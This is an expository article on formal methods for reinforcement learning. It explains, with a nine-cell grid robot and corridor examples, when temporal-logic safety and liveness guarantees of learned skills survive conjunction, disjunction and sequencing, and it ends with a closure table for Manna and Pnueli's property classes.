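# Which temporal guarantees survive when learned skills are combined

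## Skills, runs and temporal specifications

A temporal guarantee is a statement about how a system behaves over time, such as that a robot never drives into a stairwell or that it eventually reaches its charger. Engineers want such guarantees for skills, which are behaviours that a machine learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), each for one job. A delivery robot has to combine several skills, for example to avoid the stairs while it looks for the door, or to charge before it delivers. A guarantee that holds for each skill alone may fail for the combination. The vocabulary for working out when that happens comes mostly from temporal logic, which computer scientists adapted in the 1970s to prove programs correct, and from the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning.

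### A robot on a grid

In this example, a robot moves on a floor divided into a three-by-three grid. Each cell is written as (column, row), counting from the bottom left. The robot starts in (1,1). The charger is in the bottom-right corner, (3,1), and the goal is the top-right corner, (3,3). The hazard is a stairwell in the centre cell, (2,2). At each step the robot can try to move up, down, left or right, or it can stay put. A move succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the robot stays where it is.

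The nine cells are the *states* and the five choices are the *actions*. Together with the probabilities and the starting cell, they make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward and a discount factor, as most of the field does. These guide the learning but have no bearing on whether the robot ends up in the stairwell.

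A *run* is the infinite sequence of states that the system passes through (also called a path, play, trajectory or execution). If every move works and the robot drives along the bottom and up the right-hand side, its run begins (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3), and if it then parks, (3,3) repeats for ever. The reason for using infinite runs goes back to Pnueli (1977), who objected in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* that earlier theories of correctness covered only programs with a beginning and an end, which left out operating systems, where halting is abnormal. A finite behaviour can still be written as an infinite run by repeating its last state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) treat the end of a learning episode in the same way in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*.

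A *property* is a set of runs, and a run satisfies the property if it belongs to the set. "Never in the stairwell" is the set of all runs in which (2,2) does not occur.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state. One example goes right in (1,1) and (2,1), goes up in (3,1) and (3,2), and stays at the goal. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (Sproston, 2026) uses a more general kind of policy, which may depend on the whole history so far and may also randomise. Even on the nine-cell grid, some tasks need memory. Suppose the robot starts at the goal and has to visit the charger once and then settle at the goal for good. It must leave the goal at first but stay there after visiting the charger, and a memoryless policy cannot distinguish these two situations. Randomising does not help, because a policy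 that leaves the goal with some fixed positive probability will keep leaving. One bit of memory, recording whether the charger has been visited, is enough. Abate and colleagues use a task with the same structure to explain why most reinforcement learning methods for temporal tasks add this kind of memory to the state.

### What a skill is

A *skill* is a learned policy together with the states it can start from and the condition on which it stops. Sutton and colleagues introduced this idea under the name "option", and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it remains the most widely used formalism for actions that last longer than one step. In their example of opening a door, the skill can start in any state where a door is present. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the skill stops once the door is open. In general, the stopping condition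 gives each state a probability that the skill stops there.

On the grid, a skill *to-charger* might start anywhere in the bottom row, drive right and stop at (3,1), while *to-goal* starts anywhere in the right-hand column, drives up and stops at (3,3). The skills in current experiments are not much more complex. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) give an agent in a simulated city four skills, one per compass direction, each of which drives to the next intersection and stops.

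### Formulas about time

Sets of runs are exact but unwieldy, so researchers describe them with formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). Each state carries labels, here *hazard*, *charger* and *goal*, and a formula combines the labels with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and four temporal operators:

- G a, "always a": a holds now and at every later step.
- F a, "eventually a": a holds now or at some later step.
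- X a, "next a": a holds at the next step.
- a U b, "a until b": b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before it.

Pnueli used only F and G, and deliberately counted the present as part of the future, so F goal is true of a robot already at the goal. Abate and colleagues use X and U as the basic operators and treat F and G as abbreviations, where F a means "true until a" and G a means ¬F¬a, or "not eventually not a".

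"Until" is easy to misread because the definition of a U b puts no condition on what happens after b first holds. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with temporal-logic tasks, also gives this definition in plain words. A robot that reaches the goal safely and then falls down the stairs satisfies ¬hazard U goal but not G ¬hazard ∧ F goal.

Four patterns cover most everyday requirements. The "shuttle" in the table is a run in which the agent moves back and forth between the charger and the goal forever, staying in the right-hand column.

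| Formula | Reading | A run that satisfies it | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬hazard | never in the stairwell | the shuttle | any run through (2,2) |
| F goal | at the goal at least once | drive to the goal and park | park at the charger for ever |
| GF charger | at the charger again and again (*recurrence*) | the shuttle | pass the charger once, then park at the goal |
| FG goal | from some moment on, always at the goal (*persistence*) | drive to the goal and park | the shuttle |

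Informally, a *safety* property rules out something bad, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happen. G ¬hazard is a safety property. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing the robot does afterwards can change that. The other three rows are liveness properties: however long the robot has taken, it can still satisfy them. Pnueli made much the same distinction when he reduced program correctness to "invariance" and "eventuality". In this logic a run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, whereas signal temporal logic also assigns a number, the robustness, that measures the margin by which the run satisfies it.

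### Conjunction, disjunction and sequence

A run satisfies the *conjunction* of two tasks if it satisfies both, so the set of satisfying runs is the intersection of the two tasks' sets. The ordinary navigation task, G ¬hazard ∧ F goal, is a conjunction. A run satisfies the *disjunction* if it satisfies at least one of the two tasks, so the set is their union.

A policy can satisfy a disjunction on every run without reliably satisfying either disjunct. One of Sproston's examples has a choice point with two exits. The policy first takes a gamble that leads to exit one with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to the choice point. If it returns, it goes straight to exit two. Every run therefore reaches one of the exits, but the probability of reaching each exit is only 1/2.

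*Sequence* differs in kind because it joins skills rather than properties. It runs one skill until it stops, then runs the next. Sutton and colleagues add that if the first skill stops in a state where the second is not allowed to start, the second is skipped. Suppose that *to-charger* has a time limit and stops after three steps. From (1,1) it needs two successful moves in three attempts, which happens with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. In the remaining 10.4% of runs, the robot stops short of the charger, outside the right-hand column, and *to-goal* never begins.

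The combined skill generally needs memory even when neither part does. Sutton and colleagues point out that picking an object up and putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state, so the right action depends on which skill is running. A sequence of skills also differs from a formula about order. The formula F (charger ∧ F goal), "reach the charger and after that the goal", is a property that a single policy with no division into skills may satisfy.

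### Every run, almost every run, enough runs

The spinning wheels make the grid probabilistic, so satisfaction can have three strengths. In the definitions Sproston uses, a policy satisfies a property *surely* if all of its runs do, and it meets a *probability threshold* p if its runs satisfy the property with probability at least p. *Almost-sure* satisfaction means that the probability is one.

The earlier memoryless policy, which goes along the bottom and up the side, surely avoids the stairwell because a failed move leaves the robot where it was. It does not surely reach the goal, because the wheels could spin at every step and the robot would never leave (1,1). But the probability of five spins in a row is only 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and it tends to zero for longer sequences, so the policy reaches the goal almost surely. The robot needs four successful moves to get there. It completes them within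 six steps with probability 0.901 and within seven with probability 0.967, so a requirement to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95 is met with a deadline of seven steps but not six.

For safety properties in a model like this one, "surely" and "almost surely" coincide. A run that enters the stairwell does so after finitely many steps, each of positive probability, so those steps together also have positive probability. The two differ only for properties such as F goal, which a run can violate even though satisfying them remains possible after every step.

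The probability of success that a policy can guarantee depends heavily on the model. In the test environment of Sutton and colleagues, a floor with four rooms, a move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If moves on the nine cells slip in the same way and the robot can no longer stay put, any route to the goal spends at least two steps in cells next to the stairwell, with a risk of at least 1/9 each time. No policy can then reach the goal unharmed with probability above (8/9)², about 0.79, so no amount of training can meet a requirement of 0.95.

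*The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls an MDP *limit-sure* winning if policies can bring the probability of winning arbitrarily close to one, even if no single policy attains one. For plain reachability, such an MDP always has a policy that wins with probability one.

A policy can also guarantee different parts of one task with different strengths. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, construct an MDP in which a policy can satisfy one property surely and another almost surely, though no policy satisfies both surely. Their policy works in rounds. In round i it tries to reach a certain state, with probability 1/2 at each attempt, and makes enough attempts that the probability of reaching it exceeds 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. If every attempt in a round fails, the policy makes one detour,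 which ensures that the first property still holds. Infinitely many detours would violate the second property, but the probability of a detour in round i is below 2⁻ⁱ, so with probability one only finitely many occur. The rounds have to grow without limit, so the policy needs infinite memory.

### What a guarantee rests on

A *guarantee* is a statement that every run of a skill, or a stated share of runs, satisfies a property. The statement may be proved or supported by tests.

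The oldest kind is a proof. For "always" properties, Pnueli used induction, showing that the condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. On the grid, the robot starts in one of the eight border cells, and every step of the policy leads from a border cell to a border cell, so it never enters the centre. For "eventually" properties, he described a countdown, a whole number attached to each state that every step lowers until the desired condition holds. The distance to the goal (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) works as a countdown if the wheels never spin, but not if they can, because some steps then leave the number unchanged.

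In *model checking*, a computer translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the task. It combines the automaton with the policy and the model of the environment, then searches for a run that violates the formula. This is easy with nine cells, but for larger systems, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. They also find that the most mature tools for neural-network policies check one decision at a time. For instance, a tool might check that the robot never selects "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead, for any sensor noise within some bound. A policy can pass that check at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors add up.

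A *certificate* is a function on the states. Its conditions can be checked one state at a time, and together they imply that the property holds for whole runs. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) build certificates that prove a property holds with at least a given probability. Their running example is a point on a line that starts between 2 and 3, moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1, and freezes if it passes 100. The point drifts left, so it nearly always keeps returning to the negative side. But enough steps to the right can carry it past 100, so a certificate can only prove that it keeps returning with some probability below one.

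Neural networks can learn certificates for systems too complicated for hand calculation. A learned certificate guarantees nothing by itself, because the network only approximates the required function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to check the condition at individual points and bound how fast the function can change between them. Marzari and colleagues fairly observe that this changes what must be verified but does not remove the need for verification.

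Some methods estimate safety without guaranteeing it. Ascari and colleagues train a network to predict the probability that a whole skill will run safely. This is essentially the product of the probabilities that each step is safe, so three steps at 0.98 each give about 0.94. The agent then favours skills with high estimates. On the larger of their two maps, this led to 87% fewer safety violations than the same skills without the estimates, even when the network had to learn during the task. The result is good evidence of safer training, but the estimate for any particular skill is still a prediction.

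The last resort is a statistical test, which treats the skill as a black box and counts failures. If 59 independent runs all succeed, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the skill succeeds with probability at least 0.95, because a worse skill would succeed in all 59 runs with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, about 0.048. The test bounds the failure rate but does not cover the worst case. The bound also holds only for the distribution of starting states the tester sampled, and in a sequence the first skill determines where the second one starts.

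## What it means for a guarantee to survive combination

When an engineer combines two skills that each have a guarantee, asking whether the guarantees survive can mean three different things:

- *Closure.* If both properties belong to some class, such as the safety properties, does their conjunction belong to it too?
- *Joint satisfaction.* If one policy satisfies both properties on every run, does it satisfy their conjunction?
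- *Joint achievability.* If one policy satisfies the first property and another policy satisfies the second, is there a single policy that satisfies both? And does a given way of combining the two skills find it?

The same pair of properties can get a yes to one of these and a no to another.

### A one-way fork

A robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to cell x and the right path leads to cell y. The robot cannot wait or turn back, its moves always succeed, and it stays forever in whichever cell it enters. The system therefore has only two runs, one that ends in x and one that ends in y.

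Suppose a robot at a fork must go either left to x or right to y, and cannot visit both. It can satisfy the safety property "never x" by turning right or "never y" by turning left, but no policy satisfies both. "Eventually x" and "eventually y" are also achievable separately but not together. The two pairs are equivalent at this fork, because a run that never visits one place is exactly a run that eventually visits the other. Two achievable safety properties are therefore not always achievable together, so the reputation of safety guarantees for combining more easily than guarantees of progress must have some other basis.

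Closure does not explain this either. The conjunction of any two safety properties, such as "never x" and "never y", is also a safety property. A run that violates the conjunction violates at least one of its parts, and that violation is certain after finitely many steps, so the violation of the whole is too. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends this argument to properties that give each run a value instead of a verdict. Taking the lower of two values corresponds to "and", taking the higher corresponds to "or", and both operations preserve safety. But closure does not help the robot at the fork, where every run breaks the conjunction with its first move. Closure under conjunction also holds for *co-safety* properties, which are properties that any satisfying run is certain to have satisfied after finitely many steps. "Eventually x" and "eventually y"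 are co-safety properties, and so is their conjunction, because once a run has visited both cells, nothing later can change that.

If every run of a policy satisfies each of two properties, then every run satisfies both together, whether the properties describe safety, recurrence or anything else. The same is true of almost-sure satisfaction, because the runs that fail either property still have a total probability of zero. The argument breaks down for probability thresholds below one, where the chances of failure can add up. Margins also survive combination on a single run. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, point out that the robustness of "reach r and always keep q" is always the smaller of the two separate robustness values.

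An engineer who has verified that all runs of a policy satisfy each of two properties needs no further proof that they all satisfy both. This holds for "never" and "eventually" properties alike, so any difference between them must arise when two policies are combined into one.

### When one policy can do both

Two properties can each be satisfied by some policy without any single policy satisfying both. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a canoeist who can either sit still indefinitely or cross the river and hit a rock on the way. The canoeist can reach the far bank or avoid the rocks, but not both, so the best achievable value of a conjunction can be lower than the best value of either part. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in coalition logic, a formal system for what groups of agents can bring about. A group can *ensure* an outcome if it has a joint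 action that produces the outcome whatever everybody else does. Ensuring two outcomes may require different joint actions, and the group can take only one.

Coalition logic also has a case where guarantees combine. If two groups have no member in common and each can ensure its own outcome, together they can ensure both. This works because each group takes its own action, and each guarantee holds whatever outsiders do, including the other group.

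*Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) proves a related result for controllers that respond to an environment. If a specification splits into two parts that constrain separate sets of outputs, a controller for the whole exists exactly when a controller exists for each part. Running the two controllers side by side satisfies the whole specification, and any environment strategy that defeats one part also defeats the whole. A robot whose wheels must avoid the stairs and whose gripper must hold on to a parcel fits this pattern, as long as the parcel is too light to affect the steering. The fork does not fit it, because both skills use the same wheels.

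If the skills share actuators, combining them requires a search for a joint policy. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) presents a method for building controllers from temporal formulas over finite runs, taking the conjuncts of a formula one at a time. If any conjunct is unachievable on its own, no policy can satisfy the conjunction. The case where every conjunct is achievable is harder, and for it the method uses the *winning region* of each conjunct, the set of states from which some policy satisfies it whatever the environment does. This is more useful than a single policy per conjunct, because that policy is only one way of succeeding and may conflict with the other task.

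### Sound rules and complete rules

A combination rule takes two skills, or descriptions of them, and either returns one policy or reports failure. The rule is *sound* if every policy it returns satisfies both properties. It is *complete* if it returns such a policy whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that always reports failure is sound.

To show how the two kinds of property differ, we need a place where the tasks are compatible, so we replace the fork with a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Cell 1 is x, cell 5 is y, and the robot starts in cell 3. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. The robot can now achieve both tasks in either pair. It can visit both ends by going left for two steps and then right for four, and it can avoid both ends by moving back and forth between cells 3 and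 4.

Suppose the skill for "eventually x" always moves left and the skill for "eventually y" always moves right. A rule that alternates single steps from each produces the run 3, 2, 3, 2, repeating forever. Either skill alone would reach its goal in two steps, but the combination reaches neither goal. The rule is therefore unsound, even though a joint policy exists.

A better rule for combining avoidance skills is to ban every move that either property forbids. "Never x" forbids going left from cell 2, and "never y" forbids going right from cell 4. Any policy that respects both bans satisfies both properties, however often it switches between the skills' advice. At the fork, the same rule would ban both left and right, leaving no move, and would correctly report failure. "Eventually x" can't be expressed as a list of banned moves. The robot can move right from cell 3 once, or ten times, and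 still reach x later. It fails only if it never goes left for long enough.

A safety guarantee translates into a set of permitted actions for each state, so a rule can combine compatible skills step by step. Progress depends on what the robot does over many steps, so a step-by-step rule can lose it even if no single move is wrong. Safety survives when the rule keeps to the permitted actions, but an arbitrary mixture of safe policies can be unsafe. In the corridor, always moving right satisfies "never x" and always moving left satisfies "never y". A rule that alternates between them every two steps, starting with the rightward skill, would put the robot in y after the second step.

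Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, apply a similar idea to games between a system and its environment. Instead of a single winning policy, they compute a *template*, a set of conditions on moves that describes many winning policies. For a safety property, the template is a list of forbidden moves, and it captures every winning policy. For a recurrence property such as "visit d again and again", the template includes a group of moves, and if the system keeps returning to a position where one of them is available, it has to keep taking moves from the group.

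The recurrence template excludes some winning policies. In one example, the system at position a can move directly to d or to b. At b, the environment chooses whether to send it on to d or back to a. A policy with memory can try b first and move directly to d only when the environment has just sent the system back. This policy visits d infinitely often whatever the environment does. But if the environment always sends the system on to d, the policy never uses the direct move, and the template rules the policy out.

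Anand and colleagues combine several objectives by imposing all the templates together and looking for conflicts, which are positions where the templates leave no usable move. When they find one, they add the requirement that the system eventually stop visiting that position, then compute the templates again. The method is sound, because the resulting policies satisfy every objective, but it is not complete. The templates omit some winning policies, so a conflict can arise even when a joint policy exists, and the added requirement may exclude that policy. The loss may be small in practice, since the method found every winning position in all 1,400 benchmark games. However, those games came with a complete map of positions and moves, which a skill learned by trial and error usually lacks.

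### Disjunction needs commitment

A disjunction does not require the skills to be compatible. The robot needs one skill whose guarantee covers the current state, and it needs to keep following that skill. At the fork, turning left satisfies "eventually x or eventually y" even though it rules out y. The robot that alternated between left and right in the corridor failed the disjunction as well as the conjunction, because it never committed to one direction and so reached neither end.

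When actions have certain outcomes, committing to the better skill does not reduce the robustness a policy can achieve. Sharpless and colleagues prove that in this setting the best achievable robustness of "a or b" is the higher of the two separate best values. When chance or an opponent affects outcomes, a policy may be able to guarantee "a or b" from a state where no policy can guarantee either part, as with the gamble between two exits described earlier. Choosing one skill at the outset is still sound in such a system, but it is no longer complete because it misses the guarantee in these states.

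### Sequence depends on where the first skill stops

For sequences, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, give an exact condition. Let Z be the set of states in which the robot might begin. Every state in Z must be an allowed start for the first skill. Next, compute the *image* of Z, which contains every state where the first skill has some chance of stopping if it begins in Z. The sequence is certain to be executable if and only if the whole image lies inside the second skill's start states. For a longer sequence, the image takes the place of Z and the check repeats. If I₁ and I₂ are the two sets of start states, the condition for two skills is

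Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z) ⊆ I₂.

Every state where the first skill can stop, not just some of them, must be an allowed start for the second. The time-limited skill *to-charger* on the nine-cell grid fails this condition from (1,1), because only one of its three possible stopping states, (3,1), is an allowed start for *to-goal*.

The image can depend on where the first skill began. If the robot is already at (3,1), *to-charger* can stop only there and the condition holds. Konidaris and colleagues mention a skill that takes a robot through whichever door it is facing, so its starting position determines which room it ends up in and which skills it can use next. Many robot skills are simpler because they use feedback to reach the same small set of states from anywhere. A planner can check each pair of such skills once and draw an arrow from one to the other if the first is certain to end in a state where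 the second can start. It can then find an executable sequence by following the arrows.

Removing the time limit from *to-charger* fixes the handover, since the skill then stops only at (3,1). But the skill now stops almost surely (with probability 1) rather than on every possible run, because the wheels could spin for ever. The condition on stopping states restricts where a skill may stop but doesn't require it to stop.

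Even a perfect handover does not preserve every guarantee of the individual skills. If *to-charger* guarantees a visit to the charger, nothing *to-goal* does afterwards can undo that visit. But if *to-charger* also guarantees never entering (3,3), *to-goal* breaks that guarantee as soon as it succeeds. If every skill in a sequence finishes, the sequence keeps an "eventually" guarantee that any one of them has, but it keeps a "never" guarantee only if all of them have it.

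Sequencing also determines whether two reaching tasks can both be achieved. For systems without chance, Sharpless and colleagues show that visiting both x and y amounts to reaching x in a state from which y is still achievable, or y in a state from which x is still achievable. Both orders are possible in the corridor, and neither is possible in the fork.

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, built a physical system around the handover condition. Their robot had to bat a thrown ball with a flat paddle, move it past an obstacle and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. Each controller had a *domain*, the set of states from which it would bring the ball to that controller's goal. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies in the other's domain. Burridge and colleagues ranked the controllers by working backwards from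 the one that finishes the task. At every moment the robot used the highest-ranked controller whose domain contained the current state.

Without noise, each controller eventually brings the ball into the domain of a higher-ranked one, so the combination succeeds from every state in the union of the domains. It also avoids the obstacle, provided that no domain contains the obstacle and no controller lets the ball leave its domain. The weak point was that Burridge and colleagues had to estimate the domains. They used simulation for the juggling controller. For the catching controller they had neither a formula nor a simulation, so they used a cautious estimate based on juggling, and catching was the main source of failures.

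### Every start state or an average one

Most learned skills come with only an average success rate over the start states that training happened to sample. For a guarantee to survive, the handover condition requires the second skill to keep its guarantee from *every* state in its start set. A skill that fails from some of those states can still have an excellent average, because training rarely began there. If the preceding skill usually stops in one of those states, the sequence usually fails.

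According to *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021), separately learned skills fail when run one after another because they were not trained to connect. Training each skill from a wider range of starting states is one remedy, but it tends to widen the range of states in which the skill stops, so each later skill needs a still wider range of starting states. The paper's method therefore also rewards a skill for stopping in states that a second network judges similar to the next skill's starting states. This should make bad handovers rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that every stopping state is an allowed start for the next skill.

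Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, instead adapt the second skill to the first. In their simulation, a robot arm learns to reach for a cube, then grasp it, then lift it. Once a skill is good enough, they run it 500 times, save the complete simulator state at each success, and train the next skill from states drawn at random from those saved. Each new skill thus practises from the kinds of states the previous skill will leave it in. Success rates in the chain were within 0.03 of those for the skills alone.

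That is good evidence for this particular chain, but the average applies to only one predecessor. Nouri and colleagues leave using skills after different predecessors, or in a different order, to future work, and say it may require retraining. Their navigation experiment also shows that a correct handover is not enough. The walls and doorways ensure that every stopping state is among the next skill's training starts, yet the robot reached its goal in only 55.5% of episodes on new floor plans.

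A planner can also work with the uncertainty directly. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) describes plans in which each state has a probability of being an allowed start for a skill. The planner tracks the distribution of states after each skill, computes the probability that the next skill can start there, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate how likely the plan is to run to completion. If a different skill comes first, the distributions change and the planner has to recompute the product. A guarantee that holds from every start state needs only a new check that the states where one skill stops lie inside the next skill's start set.

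## Safety, liveness and the classes between them under "and", "or" and "not"

Closure concerns only sets of runs, so one proof can settle for every robot whether, for example, the disjunction of two safety properties is a safety property. Whether one skill can hand over to another, by contrast, depends on the robot, its map and its training. Closure matters in practice because the classes need different proofs, such as induction for safety and a countdown for liveness. If combining two tasks produces a property in another class, the old kind of proof may not be enough.

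### Two definitions and a distance

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the informal distinction between safety and liveness in 1977. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. Say that a finite beginning *can continue into* P if some infinite run starts with it and belongs to P. Then:

- P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot continue into P.
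- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning can continue into P.

Any infinite sequence of states counts as a continuation here, including one that no robot could drive.

The definitions differ in that a bad thing has to happen at an identifiable step, whereas the good thing may be spread over the whole run, as in "at the charger again and again". Alpern and Schneider argue that no sensible definition of liveness could be broader than theirs. If some beginning of a run could not be extended to satisfy P, that beginning would itself be a bad thing, and P would be partly a safety property.

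Many tasks are neither safety nor liveness properties. An example in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* by Manolios and Trefler (2003) translates to the grid as "start in (1,1) and eventually leave it". A run that starts elsewhere has already failed, whatever it does next, so the task is not a liveness property. A run that stays in (1,1) forever also fails, but at no particular step, so the task is not a safety property either.

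Both definitions have a geometric reading, which Alpern and Schneider took from the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. The distance between two different runs is 2⁻ʲ, where j is the number of states they share before they first differ. Runs that first differ after ten states are therefore about 0.001 apart. Suppose the robot waits at the charger for n steps, then drives to the goal and parks. Each of these runs satisfies F goal, but as n grows they approach a limit, the run that waits at the charger for ever, which does not satisfy it.

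A set is *closed* if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, and the closed sets of runs are exactly the safety properties. F goal is not closed, as the waiting robot shows. It is *open*, meaning that any run close enough to a member is also a member. If a run visits the goal, every run that matches it up to and including that visit also satisfies F goal. The open sets are the co-safety properties. A liveness property is a *dense* set, one with members arbitrarily close to every run. Only the set of all runs is both closed and dense, so the only property that is both safety and liveness is the trivial one that every run satisfies.

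### Splitting a property in two

Alpern and Schneider's best-known theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let cl(P), the *closure* of P, be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside cl(P).

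A run in both cl(P) and L must be in P, and every run in P is in both, so cl(P) ∩ L = P. L is live because every finite beginning can continue into L. If the beginning can continue into P, it can continue into L, which contains P. Otherwise, every run that starts with it lies outside cl(P) and is therefore in L.

The task ¬hazard U goal means "reach the goal, and stay out of the stairwell until then". Its closure is "no stairwell before the first visit to the goal", which a robot can satisfy by never going to either place. The liveness half, L, is F (goal ∨ hazard), "reach the goal or the stairwell at some time". A run that satisfies both must reach the goal without entering the stairwell first. The split is not unique, since F goal would also work as the liveness half.

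A computer can split a property into its safety and liveness halves. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) starts from a deterministic Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and accepts it if the machine passes through marked positions infinitely often. To get the safety half, delete every position from which the machine cannot reach a marked one, and mark all the rest. To get the liveness half, make the same deletions, but keep the original marks and send every missing transition to a new marked position that the machine never leaves. An engineer can then prove the safety half by induction and the liveness half with a quantity that counts down to the required event.

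Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, re-proved the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checked each step. They worked from the dual statement, that every property is the *union* of a co-safety property and a property whose complement is live.

### Liveness does not survive "and"

A liveness property stays live when runs are added to it, because every beginning still has the continuations it had before. A disjunction is therefore live if at least one of its parts is.

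The conjunction of two liveness properties is not always a liveness property. For example, FG goal means "from some moment on, always at the goal", and FG ¬goal means "from some moment on, never at the goal". Any finite beginning of a run can be extended to satisfy either one, so both are liveness properties. But no run satisfies both, because after the later of the two moments the robot would have to be both at the goal and away from it.

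Alpern and Schneider's second theorem shows how bad this can get. If there are at least two states, then *every* property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Let A be the set of runs that end with the robot parked at the charger for ever, and B the set of runs that end with it parked at the goal for ever. Both are live, and they have no run in common. For any property P, the unions P ∪ A and P ∪ B are live as well, and

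(P ∪ A) ∩ (P ∪ B) = P ∪ (A ∩ B) = P.

If P is "never in the stairwell", the two liveness properties are "never in the stairwell, or eventually parked at the charger" and "never in the stairwell, or eventually parked at the goal". Neither rules out any finite beginning on its own, but together they rule out every beginning that enters the stairwell. So an engineer who knows only that two requirements are liveness properties can conclude nothing about their conjunction, which could be a safety property or impossible to satisfy.

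The same holds when properties give each run a value instead of a true-or-false verdict. According to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), taking the higher of two values preserves liveness, but taking the lower does not.

In a footnote, Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin was unhappy with their definition for this reason. They considered two stricter definitions but rejected both as too narrow. Under *uniform* liveness, a single continuation must satisfy the property after every finite beginning. Under *absolute* liveness, a run that satisfies the property must still satisfy it whatever finite beginning is added in front. Absolute liveness, for instance, excludes "every request eventually gets a response", because a run without requests satisfies it but no longer does once an unanswered request is added in front. Neither definition would have met Plotkin's objection, because FG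 goal and FG ¬goal are live under both.

### Six classes

*Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) remarks that it seems hard to say anything interesting about liveness in general, and that "infinitely often" and "eventually always" may be easier. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, had already classified properties using these forms. Their classification depends on how often a condition on the run so far, such as "the robot has not yet been in the stairwell", must hold. The condition must hold always for a safety property, at least once for a co-safety property, infinitely often for a recurrence property, and always from some moment on for a persistence property. Finite combinations of safety and co-safety properties form the *obligation* class, and finite combinations of recurrence and persistence properties form the *reactivity* class.

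| Class | Example | Reading | Kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬hazard | never in the stairwell | closed |
| Co-safety | F goal | at the goal at least once | open |
| Obligation | G ¬goal ∨ F charger | if ever at the goal, then at some time also at the charger | finite combination of closed and open sets |
| Recurrence | GF charger | at the charger infinitely often | countable intersection of open sets (G-delta) |
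| Persistence | FG goal | from some moment on, always at the goal | countable union of closed sets (F-sigma) |
| Reactivity | FG ¬goal ∨ GF charger | if at the goal infinitely often, then also at the charger infinitely often | finite combination of G-delta and F-sigma sets |

"Countable" means that one can number the sets 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The classes are nested. "Never in the stairwell" is also a recurrence property, because it is equivalent to "infinitely often, the run so far has avoided the stairwell". F goal is one too, because it is equivalent to "infinitely often, the robot has already been at the goal". Both are also persistence properties, since "from some point on" can replace "infinitely often" in each rewording. The obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. Every formula of linear temporal logic describes a reactivity property.

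Some formulas belong to a lower class than they appear to. "Every order eventually leads to a delivery" imposes a separate requirement for each of possibly infinitely many orders, but Manna and Pnueli show that it is a recurrence property, because it holds exactly when there are infinitely many moments with no order outstanding.

In this classification, a property outside the safety class need not be a liveness property. "Never in the stairwell, and at the charger again and again" is a recurrence property but not a liveness property, because once a run enters the stairwell, no continuation can satisfy it. The splitting theorem still works within each of the five classes other than safety. Every property in such a class is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the liveness property belongs to the same class as the original.

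### The closure table

In this table, "yes" means that the combination always stays in the class, and "infinitely many" means countably many.

| Class | "and", finitely many | "and", infinitely many | "or", finitely many | "or", infinitely many | "not" gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | yes | yes | no | co-safety |
| Co-safety | yes | no | yes | yes | safety |
| Obligation | yes | no | yes | no | obligation |
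| Recurrence | yes | yes | yes | no | persistence |
| Persistence | yes | no | yes | yes | recurrence |
| Reactivity | yes | no | yes | no | reactivity |
| Liveness | no | no | yes | yes | sometimes liveness |

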